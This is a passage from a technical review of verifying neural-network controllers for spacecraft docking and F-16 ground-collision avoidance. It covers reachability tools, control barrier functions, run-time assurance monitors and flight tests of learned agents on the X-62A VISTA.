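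Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes would reduce the approximation errors, but the margin in the tightest corner would stay at 0.007 however small the boxes were. Sasaki and colleagues describe splitting for several other benchmarks but not for this one, so it is hard to tell how much using more boxes would help CORA or JuliaReach.

### A proof for a different controller

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, proved the safety of docking controllers of a different kind. These controllers divide the range of possible states into small cells and issue one fixed command in each. Reinforcement learning still chooses the commands, but the finished controller is a digital circuit, and a verifier can look up the exact command for a cell instead of bounding a neural network's output.

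When verification fails, their method, ReachECO, repairs the controller:

1. Compute where each box of states can go in one control period, and cut the result along the cell boundaries.
2. If a box leads to a violation, look for another command that avoids it.
3. If no command does, go back one period and look for a safe sequence of commands from there.
4. Combine the changes so that each cell still has a single command, staying close to the original controller.
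5. Repeat the verification from the earliest period that the changes affect.

Going back in step 3 matters for docking because the choice that caused a violation can come many periods before it. By the time the violation is close, the deputy may already be moving too fast to slow down in time.

Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers for the competition's docking task, repaired them, and certified all three until the deputy has docked, which takes far longer than 40 seconds. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Proof tools can therefore handle this plant over a long run with a suitable controller. The competition's own network remains unproved because the certificates cover only the repaired controllers.

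The repair can also alter behaviour that was never dangerous. Kresse and colleagues applied it to a simulated car that had no violations in 1,000 random runs but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 cells, and some of them may have looked unsafe only because the computed sets were too large. The method also divides the state space into cells, whose number grows quickly with the number of state variables. The docking controller already has more than 300 million cells.

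### Limiting the thrust instead of proving the network

Another approach is to leave the network unproved and use a filter to correct its commands in flight. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes docking environments in which such a filter enforces the same speed limit. A filter can be built with a *control barrier function*, a function of the state that is positive while the system is safe. *SCoCaT* (2026), which trains docking controllers under constraints, cites a 2022 paper that applies control barrier functions to spacecraft docking.

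For this speed limit, a natural choice is the remaining margin:

h = 0.2 + 2n · distance − speed

The filter allows only thrusts for which

dh/dt ≥ −k · h

where k is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more slowly the smaller it gets, and once it is zero it cannot fall further. At any given moment, this rule is a single linear condition on the two thrust forces, so the filter can quickly find the permitted command closest to the network's.

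In the tightest corner, h is about 0.007, and it falls by about 0.00066 per second when the deputy coasts towards the chief. With k = 0.1 per second, the filter would allow coasting for about a second and then require gentle braking, with less than 0.01 newtons of thrust. This argument holds for a network of any size, but it assumes that the filter has exact values for the deputy's position and velocity and can adjust the thrust continuously. A real filter that holds each command for a second would need to keep some of the margin in reserve.

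## Can a neural controller for the full F-16 model be verified?

Nobody appears to have verified a neural controller for the full F-16 model yet. Researchers have trained neural controllers on the model since at least 2023, but the evidence that they are safe comes from simulation. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv found no sound proof of the full 16-variable recovery, with either a neural controller or the original one. This is only weak evidence that no proof exists, because much aerospace work never appears on arXiv, and none of the searches looked specifically for the seven-variable version of the model.

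The networks trained for the F-16 are not much larger than those in the AINNCS category. The bigger obstacles are the plant and the lack of a learned controller with a known set of starting states from which it is always safe.

### A network that flies the F-16 near the ground

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to replace the outer loop. Every 0.05 seconds, the network sets the throttle and the three commands that the inner-loop regulators follow. The aircraft has to fly north along a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high, and settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet. This problem differs from the benchmark's recovery, where the pull-up from the default dive alone takes about 1,440 feet, more than the height of the corridor.

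In reinforcement learning, the usual way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty for it, and someone has to choose how heavily the penalty counts. So and Fan instead give the network a cost budget z and train it to minimise

max(worst violation during the flight, total cost − z)

The cost measures how far the aircraft is from the target altitude. The first term dominates when the budget is large, so training prioritizes staying within the limits, whereas a small budget shifts the priority to reaching the target. The network learns to fly with many budgets, and a second network estimates the smallest budget that still allows a safe flight from each state.

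| Training method | Stayed safe | Settled at the target altitude |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| CPPO, which adjusts the penalty during training | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Cost budget | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The cost budget clearly gives the best combination of settling and safety. But more of its flights settled than stayed safe, so some aircraft broke a limit before reaching the target altitude. The share of flights that both settled and stayed safe could be from 66.6 to 82.3 per cent.

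The other 17.7 per cent is not a crash rate, because a flight also counts as unsafe if it leaves the corridor or the range of the aerodynamic tables. The starting states were drawn at random, and So and Fan did not know from which of them any controller could fly safely. An aircraft in the middle of the corridor, flying at 540 feet per second and 30 degrees off north, would reach a wall in about 0.74 seconds unless it turned.

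The test is lenient about acceleration. The network may command anything from −10 to 15 g, and the safety conditions do not include the benchmark's limits of −2 and 9 g. A flight could therefore count as safe even if it would injure the pilot or damage the airframe.

A verification tool can prove a controller safe only for starting states from which it really is safe, and these results do not identify a set of such states. Someone would first have to find one, probably with the same search methods used to look for crashes. So and Fan leave the analysis of the learned controller's properties to future work.

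### A learned filter for unsafe commands

Another option is to let any controller fly the aircraft and have a filter correct its commands when they become dangerous. For spacecraft docking, the filter can use the remaining margin below the speed limit, because thrust changes the speed at once. On the F-16, an acceleration command affects the altitude only after a delay. The command changes a running total in the inner loop, which moves the elevator. The elevator then changes the pitch rate, the angle of attack and the flight path, and the altitude changes last. A filter that acted only once the altitude was critical would act too late.

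So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, solve this by looking ahead. They choose a fallback controller and consider, in effect, the quantity

M(x) = the lowest altitude the aircraft will reach from state x if the fallback controller flies from now on

This is the robustness value from the crash search without the 15-second limit. (So and colleagues also include an upper limit on altitude and use the opposite sign.) While the fallback controller is flying, M cannot decrease, because the rest of a flight cannot go lower than the whole flight does. Therefore, whenever M is positive, at least one safe command is available, the fallback's own. So and colleagues prove that M is a valid control barrier function for any fallback controller, and that the filtered aircraft stays safe from at least every starting state from which the fallback does.

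M has no formula, so a network with three layers of 256 neurons is trained on many simulated flights to predict the worst point of each. The filtered controller can then serve as a better fallback for another round of training, up to a limit of three rounds. A simple proportional controller sets the throttle because the filter needs commands that enter the equations linearly.

The filter was tested with a controller that deliberately dives into the ground. It kept the aircraft safe when starting from a visibly larger region of states than the competing filters did. However, the paper shows the F-16 result only as a plot of one two-dimensional slice of the 16-dimensional state space and gives no numbers for it.

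The theorem applies to the exact M, which the network only approximates. If the network's estimate is 50 feet too high somewhere, the filter may allow a dive that bottoms out 50 feet below ground. As So and colleagues stress, they cannot claim any safety guarantees without verification. Strictly speaking, the F-16 model also violates the theorem's assumption that the equations of motion have no jumps, because the engine's response jumps when power reaches 50. This gap can probably be repaired.

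To verify the filter, a tool would have to show that in every state where the learned M is positive, some permitted command satisfies

dM/dt ≥ −k · M

where k is a positive constant, as in the docking filter. The condition concerns a single moment, so approximation errors could not build up over the flight, just as in the VerticalCAS check by Teuber and colleagues. In exchange, the tool would have to cover the whole region that the filter treats as safe, which is far larger than the initial set of a typical benchmark.

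So and colleagues also explain that researchers don't compute the largest safe set exactly because the standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, stores values on a grid and becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. With 100 points per variable, a grid for five variables has 10 billion points and one for 16 variables has 10³².

At least one manufacturer has also tried to use reinforcement learning for the whole manoeuvre. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes from a project on the Hurjet, a jet trainer made by Turkish Aerospace. The company supplied the simulation and flight model, so this work adds no evidence about the F-16 benchmark.

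### A learned throttle with a statistical guarantee

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses the easy level of the benchmark, with airspeed and engine power as the only variables. A neural network sets the throttle every 0.1 seconds for a minute. In the basic test, the airspeed must stay within 5 per cent of the target for the last ten seconds.

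They add a shield that may replace the network's throttle setting. It predicts the next airspeed with a linear formula and puts an error band around the prediction by a method called *conformal prediction*. The method compares predictions with what happened in earlier simulated flights and finds the error q that 70 per cent of the predictions stayed within. If a new flight resembles the earlier ones, then

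next airspeed = prediction ± q, with a probability of at least 70 per cent

The shield looks six steps ahead and chooses a throttle setting that meets the requirement across the whole band, if there is one.

In the hardest test, Beirami and Islam changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, moved the target speed in mid-flight and tightened the tolerance to 2 per cent. Each controller flew 20 times:

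| Controller | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 12 of 20 |
| Network with a simple limit on throttle changes | 15 of 20 |
| Network with the conformal shield | 19 of 20 |

The shield very likely improves on the network alone. The shielded network's lead over the simple limit could easily be due to chance, since a gap of at least four flights in either direction would occur in nearly one comparison in five even if the two were equally good. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the shielded network's success rate in this test is 75 to 99.9 per cent.

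Beirami and Islam call the result a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, which seems overstated. The 70 per cent applies to a single prediction, a tenth of a second ahead. Each prediction may have up to a 30 per cent chance of error, and over six in a row those chances could add up to 180 per cent, so the method does not guarantee that all six will be within the error band. They also calibrated the band under normal conditions, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to tests under different conditions. The 19 successes are good simulation results, but the conformal bound does not explain them.

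This two-variable system is probably the best one on which to attempt a first proof for a neural controller with F-16 equations. A tool could divide all combinations of airspeed and power into small cells and compute which cells the system can move to from each one, much as Julian and Kochenderfer did for the three variables of VerticalCAS. It could place cell boundaries exactly where the thrust table has kinks and where the engine's response jumps.

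### Has anyone computed reachable sets for the F-16?

The title of a 2021 conference paper by Topcu and co-authors, cited in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024), describes data-driven reachability analysis of unknown systems with an F-16 as the case study. Measurements alone cannot limit what an unknown system does between the measured points, so a guarantee based on them also needs an assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the equations can change from one state to the next. The benchmark's engine equation has no such limit because it jumps.

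The closest sound result for a fighter is for the F-18. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) gives outer bounds on the reachable set of an F-18 with a classical controller, near a flight condition where the aircraft is prone to an oscillation called the falling leaf. The initial set extends 25 degrees to either side in angle of attack and 35 degrees per second in roll rate, far more than in most of the neural benchmarks. But the model has only seven variables, and its equations are cubic polynomials without tables or switches. The variables don't include altitude or airspeed, so the ground-collision requirement can't be stated in this model.

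Polynomial aerodynamics would help with the F-16 too, and the Morelli version of the benchmark provides them. That version still contains the engine tables and the sines and cosines of the aircraft's orientation angles, which a purely polynomial method would have to approximate while accounting for the error. The arXiv searches turned up no reachable set for this version or for the seven-variable longitudinal model.

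Another approach is to compute reachable sets for a Koopman linearisation, the kind of linear substitute that the crash-search tool FReaK uses. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues did this for four systems with three to seven variables in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021). They chose between 70 and 131 functions of the state and of time, used simulations to fit linear equations for how these functions change, and checked the result for safety at regular intervals. The method took 0.59 seconds on one instance of a biological model with seven variables, compared with 261 seconds for Flow*, which works on the original equations.

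The guarantee covers only the linear substitute, which was off by up to 5.8 per cent in simulations from the corners and centres of the initial sets. Bak and colleagues do not expect guaranteed error bounds when they have only data from a system. None of their four systems is an aircraft. FReaK applies the idea to the F-16, but a wrong prediction matters less there because the tool checks each prediction by simulation.

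A simple calculation shows why it is hard to turn such a substitute into a proof. Suppose its rates of change are wrong by at most e, and that two nearby flights separate at a rate of at most L times their distance. After a time T, the error is at most

e · (exp(LT) − 1) / L

For L = 1 per second and T = 15 seconds, this is about 3.3 million times e. The real error is probably far smaller, because the inner loop pulls disturbed flights back towards the commanded motion. But proving this requires analysing the feedback in detail, which the linear substitute was meant to avoid.

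The original F-16 problem would also suit a different ARCH-COMP category, for nonlinear plants without neural controllers. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) describe six tools and seven benchmarks in that category, and only two of the benchmarks have any hybrid features. Switching between modes therefore seems a fairly specialised problem even without a neural controller.

### What statistics could guarantee

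Conformal prediction can also bound the outcome of a whole flight, which is the approach of *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020). For the F-16 it could work like this:

1. Train a fast approximation that predicts the lowest altitude from the starting state.
2. Simulate n new flights from random starts and record by how much each prediction was too high.
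3. Find the error q that all but a small share δ of these flights stayed below.
4. For a new random start, the lowest altitude is then above the prediction minus q with a probability of at least about 1 − δ.

This guarantee would cover the simulator as it is, including its tables, kinks and switches, with any controller and any number of variables. The smallest possible δ is 1/(n + 1), so a bound of one in a million needs about a million simulated flights, which is feasible for a model that runs quickly.

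The probability is an average over the chosen distribution of starts, which makes it a poor measure of a collision avoidance system's safety. In the competition's version, perhaps 1 per cent of starts lead to a crash, probably all in the steepest and most banked corner of the starting set. A bound of 99 per cent would hold even if every flight from that corner hit the ground, yet the system exists for just such starts. Engineers could draw starts only from that corner, which would make the probability more meaningful but still would not prove the controller safe.

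### How far is the F-16 from the neural benchmarks?

Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks of the 2026 AINNCS benchmarks as fairly simple, with at most 12 inputs and six outputs. The F-16 is close to this range:

| | Largest in the 2026 suite | Learned F-16 controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | No more than 1,000 | 768 (the filter of So and colleagues) |
| Hidden layers | 5 | 3 |
| State variables | 12 | 16 |
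| Control periods in one run | 500 | 300 (15 seconds at So and Fan's rate) |

These similarities are a little misleading. The filter network has about 135,000 weights, twice as many as the docking controller, which no tool has verified. Most tools also fail on the benchmark with 500 control periods.

A neural outer loop would simplify verification in one respect, because a single network that flies the whole manoeuvre has no separate phases for a proof tool to track at once. Switching is difficult for verification tools, and the developers of both CORA and JuliaReach had to write custom algorithms for VerticalCAS, the benchmark in the suite that switches between networks.

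The kinks in the aerodynamic tables may also add little error. If a tool follows a set of states spanning one degree of angle of attack across the kink at zero, and approximates the curve by a straight line, the vertical-force coefficient is wrong by at most about 0.0006. For an F-16 weighing 20,500 pounds, with a wing area of 300 square feet and flying at 540 feet per second, that is an acceleration error of about 0.003 g. Over a five-second pull-up, the altitude would be off by about a foot, before any correction by the controller. Other kinks may be sharper, and the error stays this small only if the set stays narrow.

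The engine is a bigger obstacle to verification. If two aircraft at full throttle have engine power levels 2 units apart, one on each side of 50, those levels can differ by nearly 20 units a tenth of a second later. A designer could avoid this by keeping the throttle fixed and low during the recovery, but this would reduce performance somewhat.

The six uncertain aerodynamic coefficients are probably the hardest part. A tool can treat each unknown factor c as an extra state variable that never changes:

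dc/dt = 0

The plant then has 22 variables, and its equations become more nonlinear because the new variables multiply the old ones. In the AINNCS suite, the only plant with an explicit disturbance term is the simple steered car, whose acceleration may be wrong by 0.0001. JuliaReach treats even this error as constant throughout the run.

### How many boxes would a proof need?

The time splitting takes depends on how many quantities are uncertain at the start. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and 58 minutes for the quadrotor, or about three and a half minutes per box if each of the server's 64 cores worked on one box at a time. The table gives times for the F-16 on the same server, under the optimistic assumption that an F-16 box takes no longer than a quadrotor box. Sixteen boxes would take about as long as one, because the server could process them all at once.

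| Uncertain quantities | Two parts each | Time | Four parts each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (altitude, roll, pitch, centre of gravity; case 3S) | 16 | under 4 minutes | 256 | 14 minutes |
| 10 (the same and six coefficients; case 3W) | 1,024 | 58 minutes | 1,048,576 | 41 days |
| 16 (every state variable) | 65,536 | 2.6 days | 4,294,967,296 | 460 years |

The last row is a worst case that the benchmark does not require. Heidlauf and colleagues fix the initial values of most variables in each collision case, and in case 3Q only the altitude and the centre of gravity are uncertain. A tool could divide both ranges into 32 parts each with the same amount of computation as the quadrotor proof.

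The choice of inputs to the network also affects how much computation verification takes. With the original controller, a tool can ignore the position north, the position east and the yaw, but it can't ignore any that a neural controller reads. For example, the network by So and Fan needs at least the sideways position to stay in its corridor. A network meant only to avoid flat ground could leave out all three. If every state variable were uncertain, leaving these out would reduce the number of boxes by a factor of 8 if each variable's range were split into two parts, and by a factor of 64 if it were split into four.

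Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes would help little if a tool does not keep track of which command goes with which state. The F-16's airframe is unstable without its inner loop, so the sets computed by such a tool would grow quickly however small the initial boxes were.

### Will better tools close the gap?

There is a reasonable case that a neural controller for the full F-16 model will become verifiable. CORA's time for the quadrotor fell from more than an hour in 2022 to 33 seconds in 2026, though partly on different hardware. Sasaki and colleagues report that new software libraries cut JuliaReach's time for the less robust double pendulum from 40 to 14 minutes within a year. Training can help even more than software, as the set-trained navigation controller showed. Nobody seems to have trained an F-16 controller this way, so existing networks are probably harder to verify than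 they need to be.

The case against expecting a proof for the full model is that faster tools have not recently solved more problems. Sasaki and colleagues describe the verdicts of 2026 as essentially unchanged from 2025, and the docking controller is still unproved. Set-based training also cannot produce a proof when no tool supports the plant, as with the one-legged robot of Wendl and colleagues. If this pattern continues, proofs will remain limited to reduced models and to monitors for neural networks. Engineers are already working on monitors for real aircraft, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet.

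Both arguments extrapolate from other systems, and the answer probably depends on which claim about the F-16 is to be proved. A proof for a small initial set, with polynomial aerodynamics, known coefficients and a network trained for verification, looks achievable with moderate improvements to current tools. The model would have 16 variables, compared with the quadrotor's 12, but far fewer of them would be uncertain at the start. A proof for Case 3W, which has ten uncertain quantities and errors of 40 per cent in the aerodynamics, is much further away. It may also be impossible, because there may be starting states from which no controller could recover the aircraft.

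The seven-variable longitudinal model would be a good test of which argument is right. It includes the tables, the engine and the unstable airframe, but no rolling or turning, and it has a simple requirement, that the pilot feel between −2 and 9 g. If current tools could not verify this model even with a small network and a narrow initial set, the F-16's equations would be the obstacle, and a faster way to bound neural networks would not help much with the full model.

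## How are collision avoidance and learned control made safe on real F-16s?

Machine-learned controllers have flown modified F-16s since December 2022, apparently without a proof that any of them is safe. On the first of these aircraft, a separate monitor takes control from the learned software when the aircraft reaches a limit, and a pilot on board can do the same. Auto GCAS protects human pilots similarly, taking over only when a crash is seconds away.

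### When Auto GCAS takes over

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. It compares this path with a digital terrain map and, according to AFRL, relies on GPS for the aircraft's position. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft has cleared the terrain.

Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, explains that the manoeuvre is the same whatever the terrain, so the system has to calculate only when to start it. At low speeds, where the wings cannot produce 5 g, the system allows for a pull as weak as 2 g. The benchmark includes the manoeuvre but not the calculation of when to start it.

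The designers set three priorities, in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Avoiding the ground is the lowest priority because a pilot whose aircraft keeps pulling up during low-level flying may switch the system off and lose its protection.

To find out how late the system should act, the Air Force ran flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base from January to October 1997. The test F-16 had a button that started the same roll and pull-up whenever the nose was low. Test pilots pressed it at lower and lower altitudes, as long as they felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety after each recovery. Engineers compared the ratings with how much time had been left before a recovery would have been too late. Pilots regarded an automatic recovery as a nuisance when more than 1.5 seconds remained, so Auto GCAS may act only in the last 1.5 seconds.

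In the benchmark's default dive, the aircraft descends about 770 feet in that time, compared with only about 140 feet in a 10-degree descent at the same speed. Any safety buffer for errors in the map, the measured position and the predicted path has to fit within this height, or the system will act too early.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which is no help to one who has lost consciousness. Suplisson cites a US defence safety council's finding that the rate at which fighters flew into the ground had not changed significantly in 40 years, despite these systems and better training. In 2007, AFRL began a programme of about $26 million to prepare an automatic system for service. Tests of the production version ended in March 2013, and by December 2014 all operational Block 40 and 50 F-16s had it.

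### How many aircraft has it saved?

The latest official count is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, according to AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Heidlauf and colleagues reported six aircraft and seven lives saved in 2018. By May 2020, Lockheed Martin had counted nine F-16s and ten pilots, according to Defence Blog. If saves continued at the same rate, the total would have reached 11 aircraft around 2021, so the current figure may well be higher.

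One of the pilots the system has saved was from an allied air force and had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how the aircraft rolled upright by itself.

These counts do not give a success rate, because they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, but the 98 per cent describes the system's potential, not its measured record.

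The US Navy will also begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up work on the system for its F-16Vs after one crashed into the sea in January 2026. The United States released new flight software for testing in July, as reported in 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

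### Proving the monitor instead of the network

Auto GCAS does not depend on how the pilot makes decisions, so the pilot could be a neural network. This is the idea behind *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches an unverified controller and a simpler backup manoeuvre takes over when necessary.

Suppose engineers know a set R of states from which the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft safe from then on. In each control period, the monitor does the following:

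1. Compute every state the aircraft could pass through before the next check if it carries out the network's command.
2. If all of these states are in R, let the command through.
3. Otherwise, fly the backup manoeuvre for this period.

An aircraft that starts in R can never leave it. Either the monitor has checked that the network's command keeps it in R, or the aircraft is flying the backup, which by definition is safe when started from any state in R or any state it leads to. This holds for any network of any size, so engineers have to prove only that the backup works from every state in R and that the prediction in step 1 is correct.

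As in the VerticalCAS check by Teuber and colleagues, prediction errors cannot build up from one period to the next. But finding R requires following the backup manoeuvre to its end from every state in the set.

### A barrier function for altitude

A monitor of this kind takes over abruptly. The control barrier function in the docking example works more gradually, and the same rule can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude. Let h be the height above that floor. The filter allows only commands for which

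dh/dt ≥ −k · h

With k = 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, and at up to 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above. At the floor it may not descend at all. An aircraft that always descends as fast as the rule permits follows

h(t) = h(0) · exp(−kt)

so it gets ever closer to the floor without crossing it.

The difficulty is that a pilot cannot set the rate of descent directly. While the aircraft follows the limit at a descent rate v, it has to slow its descent by k · v every second, and the wings may not be able to do that. For an aircraft descending at 500 feet per second, treated as moving only vertically, the choice of k has these consequences:

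| k (per second) | Height at which the filter intervenes | Load factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 ft | 2.6 g |
| 0.19 | 2,600 ft | 4 g |
| 1 | 500 ft | 16.5 g |

The inequality would permit a dive from which no F-16 could recover if k were 1, and would interfere with many harmless descents if k were 0.1. If the limit is 4 g, the best k is about 0.19. Even then, this simple rule intervenes at twice the necessary height, because a steady 4-g pull could stop the same descent within about 1,300 feet.

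### How Guardrails blends two sets of commands

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes Guardrails, a filter that predicts the outcome of a backup manoeuvre instead of using a fixed formula for height. Its developers flew it on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. They believe it was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

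The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. Guardrails computes

M = the smallest margin to any limit during the backup turn, if the turn began now

and also requires that the aircraft complete the turn within a fixed time. So and colleagues trained a network to estimate a similar quantity, whereas Guardrails computes it in flight from equations of motion. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

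command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command

λ = exp(−β · M), or 1 if M is negative

Here β is a positive number that sets how close to a limit the backup starts to matter. Suppose β is 0.005 per foot. When M is 1,000 feet, λ is below 0.01 and the pilot has almost complete control. When M is 100 feet, λ is about 0.61. If the pilot then commands 0.5 g and the backup commands 1.5 g, the aircraft receives a command of 1.1 g.

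At the edge of the safe set, M is zero, so the aircraft flies the backup turn alone, which keeps it inside. Most barrier-function filters also require calculating how M changes with each state variable. Blending avoids this calculation, which takes a lot of computation for models with many variables.

The prediction model has eight variables: three for orientation, three for position, and one each for roll rate and load factor. It treats the aircraft as a point that always moves in the direction of its nose. Roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag. The model has no variable for airspeed, and it omits wind as well as the aerodynamic tables and engine that make the benchmark hard to analyse.

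On the aircraft, a Lockheed Martin module called SACS sends the measured state to Guardrails. Guardrails sends back a roll rate and a load factor, which SACS and the existing flight controls turn into movements of the control surfaces.

### What happened in the Guardrails flights

The tests covered 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

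| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor from 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both limits held, with some bobbing up and down |
| A boundary on the map (geofence) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |
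| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once, about 5 degrees nose-down | Both held, with a bank of about 60 degrees and commands of 1 to 3 g |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Geofence and floor held, with slight load-factor overshoots |

In one of the combined tests, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75° ≈ 3.9 g, just under the 4-g limit.

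The mathematical guarantee is that an aircraft obeying the model's equations never leaves the safe set if it starts there, assuming it stays safe after finishing the backup turn. The real jet kept to its altitude limits and geofence in experiments, but the proof does not guarantee this. In the model, load factor approaches its command smoothly and never passes it, so limiting the command is enough. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and its load factor overshot the command. The developers suggest adding a margin or using a more detailed model of the response.

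Fourteen successes are also a small sample. If the test points were independent trials, fourteen successes would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 19 per cent. But the developers chose the tests by hand, and the pilot's deliberate attacks made them harder than ordinary flying.

The tests were milder than the benchmark in another way. The floor was an imaginary line thousands of feet above the desert, and in the test that combined it with the geofence, the aircraft approached the floor at 5 degrees nose-down, compared with 72 in the benchmark. The backup turn assumes a bank angle of less than 90 degrees, so the tests provide no evidence about recovery from an inverted dive.

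They also give no direct evidence about learned controllers, since the filter was supervising a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested an earlier filter with a neural network, but only in simulation. The network had learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed through reinforcement learning. It flew a model of the VISTA, built from flight data, towards another aircraft, and the filter had to command the evasive manoeuvre.

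### How learned controllers got permission to fly

The X-62A could carry learned controllers because the Air Force had already built it to fly with untested software. Its simulation system makes it handle like other aircraft, from small Cessnas to a 747. The simulation software runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*.

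A system of *safety trips* monitors more than 200 limits. The Air Current reports that the Air Force first proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it prepared the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. If the aircraft exceeds a limit, the experimental software disconnects and the safety pilot can fly the aircraft as an ordinary F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, researchers can therefore skip the normal flight-test process for new control software and go from a basic design through the simulator to a flight on the same day.

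Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, made the same case for learned software. He told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the aircraft can carry very immature programs that may perform poorly, without ever really putting the crew at risk. He also said that people find machine-learning algorithms hard to scrutinise, so testing them requires stronger protection.

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. AFRL describes the 12 flight tests as a mix of dogfighting and longer-range engagements against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran part of the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. A safety pilot was on board to take over if needed.

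In 2023 the agents flew dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents had learned by flying billions of simulated engagements, which at first had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added one before the live flights. Valpiani said flights began only once the simulations were routinely safe, and the pilots on board never had to take control during the preparatory flights. The dogfights started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on attacks.

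The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so a proof about one version of the learned software could have been out of date by the next flight, while the safety trips could stay the same.

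More recent flights have followed the same pattern:

- Shield AI (2025), which develops agents for the X-62A, describes three phases of validation before a live flight, beginning with tests in simulation.
- In a missile-evasion project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin trained an agent on billions of simulated missions and tested it in a detailed F-16 simulator before it flew. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) adds that new monitoring software measured how closely its behaviour in flight matched the simulations.
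- In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, as described by Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. A parallel project tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. The account by Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not say how well the rules worked.

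In July 2026, learned control moved beyond this one research jet. DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. The kit, developed under a programme called VENOM, leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged. Pilots had checked the modified aircraft without an agent in June, according to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. On the first autonomous flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back for the landing, Aerospace America reports.

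DARPA's announcement says that a switch between human and AI control keeps these flights safe. It does not mention anything like the X-62A's safety trips. If these flights have none, the pilot is the main monitor. That is weaker protection near the ground or another aircraft, because a person needs time to notice a problem and react.

Engineers can also combine several kinds of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted one. A run-time assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence. Safety trips and a human safety pilot would back up that system if it failed.

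### The recovery has to work from every switching point

Run-time assurance makes the size of the network irrelevant, but it shifts much of the difficulty to the set R. The monitor may switch too late if R includes a state from which the recovery fails, and it raises false alarms if R leaves out many states from which the recovery would work. Guardrails had a mild form of the false-alarm problem, because it began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. Improving the backup manoeuvre or adjusting the blend could make it less cautious, but giving the pilot more control near the floor tends to worsen the bobbing that occurred there.

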